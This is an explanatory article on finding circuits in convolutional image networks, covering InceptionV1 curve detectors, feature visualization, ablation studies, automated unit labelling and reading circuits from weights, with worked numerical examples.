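# Finding circuits in convolutional image networks: methods, results and limits

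## What a circuit in an image network is

A circuit in a neural network is a small set of units, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a computation a person can describe. Researchers worked out the first detailed examples in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2014. The classifier takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Training gradually adjusted millions of weights until most of the answers were right. Programmers did not write the classification rules, so whatever rules the network follows are in those weights.

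Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the mechanisms a network uses to solve general classes of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from work on why a model made one particular decision. Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what the network will do, even on inputs nobody has tried, or to change its behavior deliberately.

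### Channels, filters and the grid between two units

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), a convolutional layer convolves the previous layer's output with a set of learned filters, then passes every result through the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some layers add pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

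A convolutional layer slides filters across its input. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A first-layer filter covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products to get a single number, then moves the filter two pixels and repeats. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers that maps where its pattern occurs in the picture. The layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 grids, each 55 by 55 after pooling.

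Each of these grids is a channel. The same filter applies at every position, so a channel that responds to an ear in one corner of the picture also responds to an ear in any other corner, at the corresponding place in its grid. So it makes sense to count the whole channel as one unit (many papers say "neuron"). In the last layers, which are usually fully connected and have no grid of positions, a unit is a single neuron.

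From the second layer on, filters take in channels instead of colours. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel, output channel. Fix the two channels and a flat grid remains. For a 5x5 filter that grid holds 25 numbers, and those 25 numbers are the entire direct connection between the two units. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier unit at that offset excites the later unit, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Written out, the activity of unit *j* at position *p* is

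$$y_j(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_d W_{ij}(d)\,x_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $x_i(p+d)$ is the activity of earlier unit *i* at offset *d* from *p*, $W_{ij}$ is the grid of weights from *i* to *j*, and $b_j$ is the bias, a constant that training sets along with the weights.

An invented case shows the arithmetic, with 3x3 filters to keep the sums short. Earlier unit A responds to short vertical strokes and earlier unit B to short horizontal ones. A later unit C takes input from both through these grids, with a bias of −1:

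$$W_{AC}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{BC}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-0.75&-0.75&-0.75\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a vertical line through the patch gives A an activity of 2 at each of the three positions in the middle column, and a horizontal line gives B an activity of 2 at each of the three positions in the middle row.

| Patch contains | From A | From B | Bias | Sum | C after ReLU |
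|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cross | 6 | −4.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal line | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −5.5 | 0 |

So C detects vertical lines that nothing crosses. Anyone who knows what A and B respond to can work this out from the two grids, without running the network on any images, and can also predict the effect of changing the weights or bias. Setting the three negative weights to zero would make a cross score 5, the same as a bare line. Making them positive instead and lowering the bias to −6 would make C respond only to crosses (4.5, against 0 for either line alone), which is a logical AND. A real unit is harder to interpret mainly because it has dozens or hundreds of such grids coming in, and because its input units aren't labelled with what they respond to.

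### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A *feature* is a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Formally, it is a function that assigns one number to each input. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. The simplest direction is a single unit, with a weight of one on itself and zero on the rest. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that combinations are worth studying because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, while some combination of units responds to just one.

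A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. It can be described as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are weights. A, B, C and their two grids make a very small circuit. The circuits that Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features, but a circuit can be any size.

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, from InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Superposition* is a proposed explanation for such units, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. This is geometrically possible because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A unit can be polysemantic whether or not superposition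 is the cause. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay labeled "working hypothesis", Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network in which the field found its first example.

*Ablation* means removing a unit or a connection to see what goes wrong without it. When removing a unit, the experimenter replaces its activity with zero, its average activity, or its activity on another image. The choice can affect the result. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that using the average damaged their networks more than using zero, although the average might seem the gentler substitute.

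### Three claims, offered as speculation

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 and rests on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study just as rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

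Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and cited as a precedent three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea one may believe, even if it could turn out to be as false as Schwann's third claim.

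The claim about circuits depends on the claim about features, because a circuit is made of connections between understandable features. Universality is less essential. If it held in full, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few important networks and study each from scratch. The 2020 paper that made these claims described its evidence for universality as anecdotal.

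### Whether units mean anything

The argument therefore depended mostly on the claim about features, which researchers had been debating for years. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues adjusted an input image step by step until it activated a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus instead projected a unit's activity back to the pixels that caused it. They found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The photographs that strongly activated one fifth-layer unit had no apparent subject in common, but the projections showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

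The first serious doubt came a month later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit and found that they looked alike. But so did the images collected for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the units in the layer. This was true both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single units are not special. However, they judged the similarity by eye and compared only the few top-ranked images for each unit or direction.

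Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a score instead of visual judgement to decide what a unit detects. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. They divided the area the two shared by the area they covered together, and counted the unit as a detector if that ratio exceeded 0.04. They then rotated the layer, which turns its units into random mixtures but loses no information. The rotated layer could discriminate between images as well as before, but its directions matched fewer concepts, so the original units are special after all, at least by this measure. The 0.04 threshold is low, although they report that changing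 it does not affect how networks rank. A unit that responds to something outside the list of concepts also scores badly, even if a person can clearly see what it responds to.

A unit might also be meaningful without affecting how well the network performs. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity score, which is high when the unit is active for one class of image and quiet for the others, and then ablated units one at a time. Ablating a highly selective unit did no more harm than ablating an unselective one. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, ablating more selective units tended to do less harm (a rank correlation of −0.43).

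Within months, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the result but showed that it leaves out large effects on individual categories. In a version of AlexNet that sorts scenes into 365 categories, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A large drop in one category barely changes an average over 365. This seems a good answer to the worry about importance. Tests of a circuit by ablation also need to measure the effect on the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain, because an overall average can hide it.

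This earlier work studied what units respond to and how much they matter. Explaining how a unit comes to respond as it does requires examining weights, but researchers seldom did so beyond the first layer, where the inputs are plain colours and the filters make sense as small pictures. Voss and colleagues believed that the circuits project was the first to match weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

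The project took the form of a "thread" in Distill, an online journal that was experimenting with new kinds of scientific publishing. The team planned to try to understand each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units and its connections. It published nine articles, from *Zoom In* to *Weight Banding* (8 April 2021), under the editorial label "early stage exploratory research". In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk based on the thread, Olah gave the team's own estimate that it understood about 3,000 units "quite well", with some 80 per cent coverage of the early layers. He also acknowledged that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

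### What an identified circuit is good for

The most direct use of an account of a circuit is to predict what happens when someone edits the weights, as the invented example did for crosses. If the prediction fails, the account is wrong. Olah reports that InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right after an edit removed its detector for right-facing heads and necks. *Curve Detectors*, another article of the thread, describes the larger hope that, if every unit were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering a whole network. A statement about one circuit is testable but covers only a tiny part of what the network does, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that enough such statements would add up to an account of its behaviour.

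Finding a circuit takes several steps, and their order matters. The investigator first establishes what the units respond to, since a weight between two unlabelled units explains nothing, and then reads the grids of weights that connect them. A network has too many weights to read them all, so the investigator next uses an algorithm to search for the units and connections that matter to a given behaviour. Any circuit found by reading or searching is a hypothesis, which the investigator must test by ablation, by editing, or by running the circuit on its own and comparing its output with that of the full network. Polysemantic units complicate the first step, because a unit with several unrelated meanings has no single label to use in the later ones. Researchers have tried to address this by training a second network to separate the mixed units into cleaner features, and by training the original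 network in modules so that there is less to untangle.

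## Establishing what a unit responds to

Reading weights requires labelling units, and calling a unit a "curve detector" involves several claims. The circuits team set out four when it studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Curves themselves must cause the response, rather than something that tends to occur alongside them. The unit must respond to curves of any colour, brightness or texture. It should have no second, unrelated trigger. Together, the ten units should cover every orientation. No single test can establish all four claims, so the team ran several, mostly on unit 379 (3b:379 for short).

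### Making an image that excites the unit

Feature visualization produces an image to order. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version that later work on InceptionV1 mostly follows. It starts from random noise. For every pixel, a program computes whether a slight change would raise or lower the unit's activity. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats this 2,560 times. If $y_j(p;x)$ is the activity of unit *j* at position *p* when the network sees image *x*, the goal is

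$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} y_j(p;x)-\lambda R(x)\right]$$

The first term is the unit's average activity over all positions *P*. The second, $R(x)$, stands for any regularizer that keeps the image looking natural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Without the second term, the image fills with high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they attributed part of the noise to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the computed changes. There are several remedies, known as regularization, and each has a drawback. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes the noise but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly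 before each step leaves only patterns that still excite the unit after such changes. A third approach confines the search to images that a second model, trained on photographs, can generate. It gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear whether a detail came from the unit or from the second model.

Optimizing an image to excite a unit gives causal evidence about what the unit responds to. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur, grass and a collar, any of which might excite the unit. In an optimized image, everything appears either because it raised the unit's activity or because the regularization put it there.

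A single optimized image can still mislead. For one InceptionV1 unit, the optimized image showed two eyes and some downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences in texture and style between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all of them had fur. The photographs that excited the unit were consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

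When the circuits team optimized images to activate the curve units, they got curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded variety among the images. The units are therefore unlikely to have a second trigger of similar strength. This result shows little about weaker responses, because optimization seeks only the strongest response.

### Photographs from the whole range of activity

The next test therefore uses real images sampled at every level of the unit's activity, not only the highest. Across the dataset, 3b:379 is active in about 11 per cent of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and positive values become exponentially rarer as they increase. Curves like the one in the visualization produced the highest activity, while curves that were too flat, tilted or otherwise flawed produced weak activity. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images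 with no arc. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the unit's activity, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The unit's activity separated the four groups cleanly. Some of the images sorted as unrelated had excited the unit, and many of those turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

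Photographs that excite a unit may also share features that it doesn't respond to. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the activity of each unit in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gives that unit's exact contribution to the value before the ReLU. They then visualized the contributions together and found that they followed the curved edge in the image.

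A harder difficulty is that strong responses are so rare. Most of the images in which the unit is active at all excite it only weakly, and there the labels are much less tidy. The team argued that a strong response should count for more than a faint one, since it has more effect on later layers, and weighted each level of activity by its size as well as its frequency:

$$\text{contribution of level } a = a\cdot p(a)$$

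By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. That may be right, since Cammarata overlooked some faint curves, but it is an interpretation, and 55 per cent is lower than the name "curve detector" suggests.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The angle and radius of a curve are known exactly in a drawing but not in a photograph, so researchers who record from animal brains have long used drawings. Researchers studying curve units drew curves of every orientation and many degrees of curvature and recorded the units' response to each. The best drawings raised the units' activity as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

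Drawings can also test how a unit responds to shapes that resemble its preferred one. A unit that responded to anything with roughly the right tilt would respond to sharp corners as well as to curves. Drawn angles produced weak responses when either arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and a stronger one when both did. The response grew as the corner was rounded off in stages. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations also produced a partial response, which makes some sense if a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius. The drawings also revealed a weakness, in that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activity by several standard deviations.

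A *tuning curve* plots a unit's activity against one property of the stimulus. The team took photographs that excited one curve unit and rotated them step by step. The unit's activity fell in a bell shape on both sides of the best angle, and as one unit stopped responding, the next started. This was the only test of the claim about the family as a whole. It also revealed gaps, the largest near the top of the circle, which units responding to curves in two orientations partly fill. Unlike the curve units in mixed3b, those in the two layers before it also respond, more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way.

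Drawings alone are not enough to establish what a unit responds to. In the following layer, unit 4a:406 responded to drawn curves like an upward-facing curve detector, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excited it were of cups and pans seen from above at a slant. It is better described as a detector for tilted circles, which fits its responses at all three angles.

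Olah and colleagues count these tests as four of seven arguments that the units detect curves. The other three depend on the weights. They wrote that even all seven together do not rule out the possibility that the units also respond, in rare cases, to something else. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. InceptionV1 has thousands of units, too many to study each one for months, but the team thought that a quick look at a visualization and a few photographs was usually enough to identify a unit's main function correctly.

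### Labelling units automatically

Network Dissection, which came up earlier as evidence that single units are special, was an early way to label units without a person looking at each one. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues treated each unit as if its job were to mark out one concept in an image. If $M_k(x)$ is the region of image *x* where the activity of unit *k* is in its top 0.5 per cent, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled as concept *c*, then the overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), is

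$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums cover the whole dataset, and the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds the 0.04 threshold.

The threshold is this low partly because of how the score is calculated. The method sets the unit's region to about 0.5 per cent of the pixels. If a concept covers 5 per cent, even a unit whose region lies entirely inside it can score no more than 0.5/5, or 0.1. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels. The score therefore partly measures how common a concept is. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method because only a small fraction of units pass, even in the network that scored best, and because an overlap with "bed" does not show that the network uses the unit to recognize beds.

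Later methods dropped the fixed list of annotated regions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reviewed and tested the main ones in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to find the best match for a unit in a list of words. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description from the images that most strongly activate the unit. MAIA comes closest to what the circuits team did by hand, because a language model runs its own experiments, generating or editing images to test how the unit responds. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

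Researchers had usually checked such labels by showing people the images that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fitted. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this test is too easy to pass. The label "animal" fits every top image of a unit that responds only to dogs, even though most animals do not activate it. They instead chose images from the unit's whole range of activity, paid raters to mark which ones contained the labelled thing, and computed the correlation between those marks and the unit's response. They did this for 100 units in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 100 in a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutional layers.

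| Method | Average correlation with the unit's activity |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept only) | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT (picks from the dataset's own class names) | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

These correlations are low. A label with a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent (0.19 squared) of the variation in the unit's activity. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label can't track a response that varies by degrees, and the raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. The ranking of the methods is still informative. Those built on language models did no better than simpler ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that they look only at the strongest responses and so produce descriptions that are too specific. The best-scoring method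 was the only one fitted to the whole range of responses.

More recent pipelines build a check into the labelling. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, a language model is given up to five samples that strongly excite a feature and writes one sentence describing them. It then sorts new samples by whether they match the sentence. Adding heatmaps of where the model attends typically improved the score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The non-matching samples are random, so a vague description can pass the check. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) proposes and checks descriptions in the same way for neurons in the visual system of monkeys, using a computer model in place of each neuron.

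*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates a different judgement, which is whether a unit has a clear meaning. It uses a unit's example images to compute how clear and how polysemantic the unit will seem to people. In tests, the computed measures often did better than human participants. An investigator could use such measures to decide which units to distrust before examining any weights.

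### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a visualization explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit, some that produced high activation and some that produced low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

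Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimized images as references and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for optimized images and 73 per cent for photographs. People who worked with such networks did no better than others, and units picked for their attractive visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

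The advantage of feature visualization is supposed to be causal, and this task does not require causal knowledge. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does. They took a photograph that excited a unit and made two versions, each with a different place covered by a plain square in the average colour of what it hid. Participants had to say which version excited the unit more. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 68 per cent with optimized images, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other alternatives. The optimized images therefore helped, but gave people no measurable advantage over the other reference images.

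Both experiments used one network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks with between 6.8 million (InceptionV1) and 89 million parameters, trained on between about one million and 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and found no benefit from larger networks or more training data. With photographs as references, every network scored around 80 per cent, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. There had been some reason to expect improvement, since a larger network has more units and less need for one unit to represent several features.

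Another result from the same study matters more for circuits, because a later layer receives a unit's moderate responses as well as its strongest ones. In all the trials so far, the two photographs to choose between were the most and least exciting in the dataset. For two of the networks, the experimenters made the choice slightly harder by taking photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimized references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy. A label based on a unit's strongest responses may therefore be a poor guide to its moderate ones.

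Even the 80 per cent was an overestimate. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reran the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, probably because the unexciting references still let them rule out a wrong answer. When scores are measured from these baselines, the ranking of the two networks reverses.

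Colin and colleagues asked participants to click where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in their own words, instead of choosing between two images. They tested features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from six vision transformers, rather than single units. Four of the six were "foundation models", trained on broad data for general use, and all four scored below a network of the same size trained on labelled categories. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model that came last on the clicking task and near the bottom on descriptions, so confidence is apparently poor evidence of understanding a feature.

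### When a visualization takes another route

Even without human error, a visualization can mislead if it excites a unit in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested for this in an ordinary InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the units of the last layer, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one category. For each category, they made a visualization, fed it back through the network and compared the activity in every earlier layer with the activity that photographs of the same category produce. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different categories.

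The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. For much of the network, then, an image optimized for the cat unit was processed no more like photographs of cats than like photographs of pizza, yet it still excited the cat unit at the end. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. However, the test concerns units at the end of the network. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, so there are far fewer layers in which optimized and natural images could be processed differently.

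They also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose an investigator knows a unit's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them, and uses these to predict the response to every other image. Call the prediction *D*. For any unit *f* there is another possible unit *f′* with exactly the same extremes for which

$$\max_x |f'(x)-D(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

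In the worst case, a prediction of a unit's response based only on the images that produce its highest and lowest responses is no better than always guessing the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, such as those that only increase. It does not show that trained networks contain units this unpredictable, but it does mean that the extremes alone cannot establish what a unit responds to. Photographs from the whole range of responses and drawn stimuli supply the further evidence needed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

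### Do units with a clear meaning matter?

A correct label could still belong to a unit that the network hardly uses. The dispute over this began with the ablation experiments described earlier, and it turns on a particular measure. Morcos and colleagues took a unit's average activity on its best category, $\mu_{\max}$, and its average on all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and defined its class selectivity as

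$$s=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on beds and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only for beds scores 1. This score did not predict how much overall accuracy fell when a unit was removed, but Zhou and colleagues found that it did predict the largest loss on any single category. When they removed the ten units that mattered most to a category together, accuracy on that category fell by more than 40 percentage points, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

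Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, replied that ablation is the wrong tool. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little, however important the information is. And removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. So they changed the training. To the usual measure of error they added a term that rewarded or punished average selectivity:

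$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\bar{s}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. On one set of small images this improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. A check showed that the selectivity had mostly not moved from single units to combinations of units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the selectivity of single units may mislead researchers. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that selective units matter for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

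These results are a reason not to assume that a tidy unit is an important one, but they undermine the study of circuits less than the titles suggest. A circuit describes a particular network, and training a network to do without selective units produces a different one. Class selectivity also differs from having a clear meaning. A perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity, because curves occur in clocks, cups, wheels and dogs, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita that did, for a feature close to curves. Removing units sharply tuned to the orientation of an edge hurt accuracy more than removing units that were not.

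## Reading a circuit from the weights

Once investigators have labelled the units in two neighbouring layers, they can begin to interpret the weights between them. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the instructions and the feature visualizations serve as names for the variables. A good visualization makes the weights easier to understand, but it is only partial evidence of what a unit represents.

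### From one unit to a pattern

The method in *Visualizing Weights* begins with a single unit in the later layer. If its filter is 5x5 and the layer before has 256 channels, then 256 grids of 25 numbers lead into it, or 6,400 weights. Nobody can take in that many at once, so the investigator ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and starts with the largest. One common measure of size is

$$\lVert W_{ij}\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_d W_{ij}(d)^2}$$

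where $W_{ij}(d)$ is, as before, the weight from earlier unit *i* to later unit *j* at offset *d*. Because of the squaring, a strongly inhibitory grid ranks as high as a strongly excitatory one.

The investigator then groups the top inputs into families by their labels. A family is a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as the same curve at different angles. Ten strong inputs to the later unit may seem separate but all detect the same curve at different angles.

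Next the investigator draws each grid as a small picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, and lines up the members of a family side by side. The pictures show where in the patch the input raises the later unit's activity and where it lowers it. The investigator then checks whether this pattern makes sense given the two units' labels. In Olah's example, a unit for long-snouted dog heads facing right feeds a unit for a head with a neck, and the positive weights lie on the side where a right-facing dog has its head.

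One can also slice the weights by position instead of by input. At each position in the filter, the weights from all the inputs together form one direction in the earlier layer, and feature visualization can produce an image for that direction. For a car-detecting unit, the images show windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. This gives a quick overview, but if the unit responds to two unrelated things at the same position, the image mixes them.

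### Multiplying out a bottleneck

In InceptionV1, a narrow layer called a bottleneck often sits between the units being studied. It is a 1x1 convolution that combines the channels at each position into a much smaller number. A 3x3 or 5x5 convolution then works on that smaller set, which reduces the computation the large filters need. Because the bottleneck squeezes a lot of information into few channels, its units are often polysemantic and hard to label. The circuits team therefore skipped it by multiplying the weights into and out of it to get a single set.

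Let $U_{ik}$ be the single weight from input *i* to bottleneck channel *k*, and $V_{kj}(d)$ the grid from *k* to the later unit *j*. The multiplied-out weights, which the team calls expanded weights, are

$$W_{ij}(d)=\sum_k U_{ik}\,V_{kj}(d)$$

This invented example has an input A, a later unit C and two bottleneck channels, K1 and K2. The table shows only the middle row of each 5x5 grid.

| Route | Weight from A | Middle row of the grid into C | Product |
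|---|---|---|---|
| Through K1 | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 |
| Through K2 | −1 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| Sum | | | −1, 2, 5, 2, −1 |

According to the bottom row, A excites C near the centre and inhibits it at the edges. But the calculation ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, and multiplied-out weights describe an input's effect only when the ReLU isn't setting values to zero. Suppose A has an activity of 1, nothing else is active and the biases are zero. K2 then receives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the second route contributes nothing and the true effect is 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. If other units have already brought K2 to 3, however, A lowers it to 2, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and the bottom row is exactly right.

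The same method works across several layers. The team replaced each non-linear operation with the closest linear one, then computed these weights as gradients, meaning how much the later unit changes per small change in the earlier one. Looking further back sometimes gives a simpler explanation of what a unit does. Unit 208 in mixed3b combines several units that each respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other. The weights from one layer further back show that this combination represents an absence of colour in the centre.

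### How the network assembles a curve

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and less sophisticated curve detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5x5 grids of weights that link the early curve detectors to the later ones. When the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights in the shape the later unit detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. When they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along that curve are negative.

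Three schematic grids show only the signs of the weights. The first connects an early detector of arches (∩) to a later detector of arches. The second connects an early detector of cups (∪) to the same later arch detector. The third connects an early and a later detector of curves that bulge to the right (⊃).

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&+&+&+&0\\+&0&0&0&+\\+&0&0&0&+\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&-&-&-&0\\-&0&0&0&-\\-&0&0&0&-\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&+&+&0\\0&0&0&0&+\\0&0&0&0&+\\0&0&0&0&+\\0&0&+&+&0\end{pmatrix}$$

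The later unit adds up evidence for a curve piece by piece. At each point where an arch should pass, a small arch-like curve touching that point raises the total, and a small cup-like curve lowers it. The third grid is the first one rotated by 90 degrees, because rotating the preferred curve also rotates the weights. If the early unit prefers a slightly tilted curve, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arch that the tilted curve fits better.

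This reading agrees with the team's earlier measurements on images. The images that pushed unit 3b:379 furthest below zero contained curves in other orientations, as expected from the negative weights. Straight lines excited the curve units a little, which makes sense if line detectors are among their inputs. The inhibition may also explain why the early curve detectors respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while the later ones don't respond to them.

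The curve units respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This response comes from units for "combed" edges in an earlier layer, which feed into later curve detectors. Its purpose is unclear, and *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations without favouring any. The response might help to detect objects such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or it might help to detect fur. It might also be a by-product of a convenient way to wire up inhibition.

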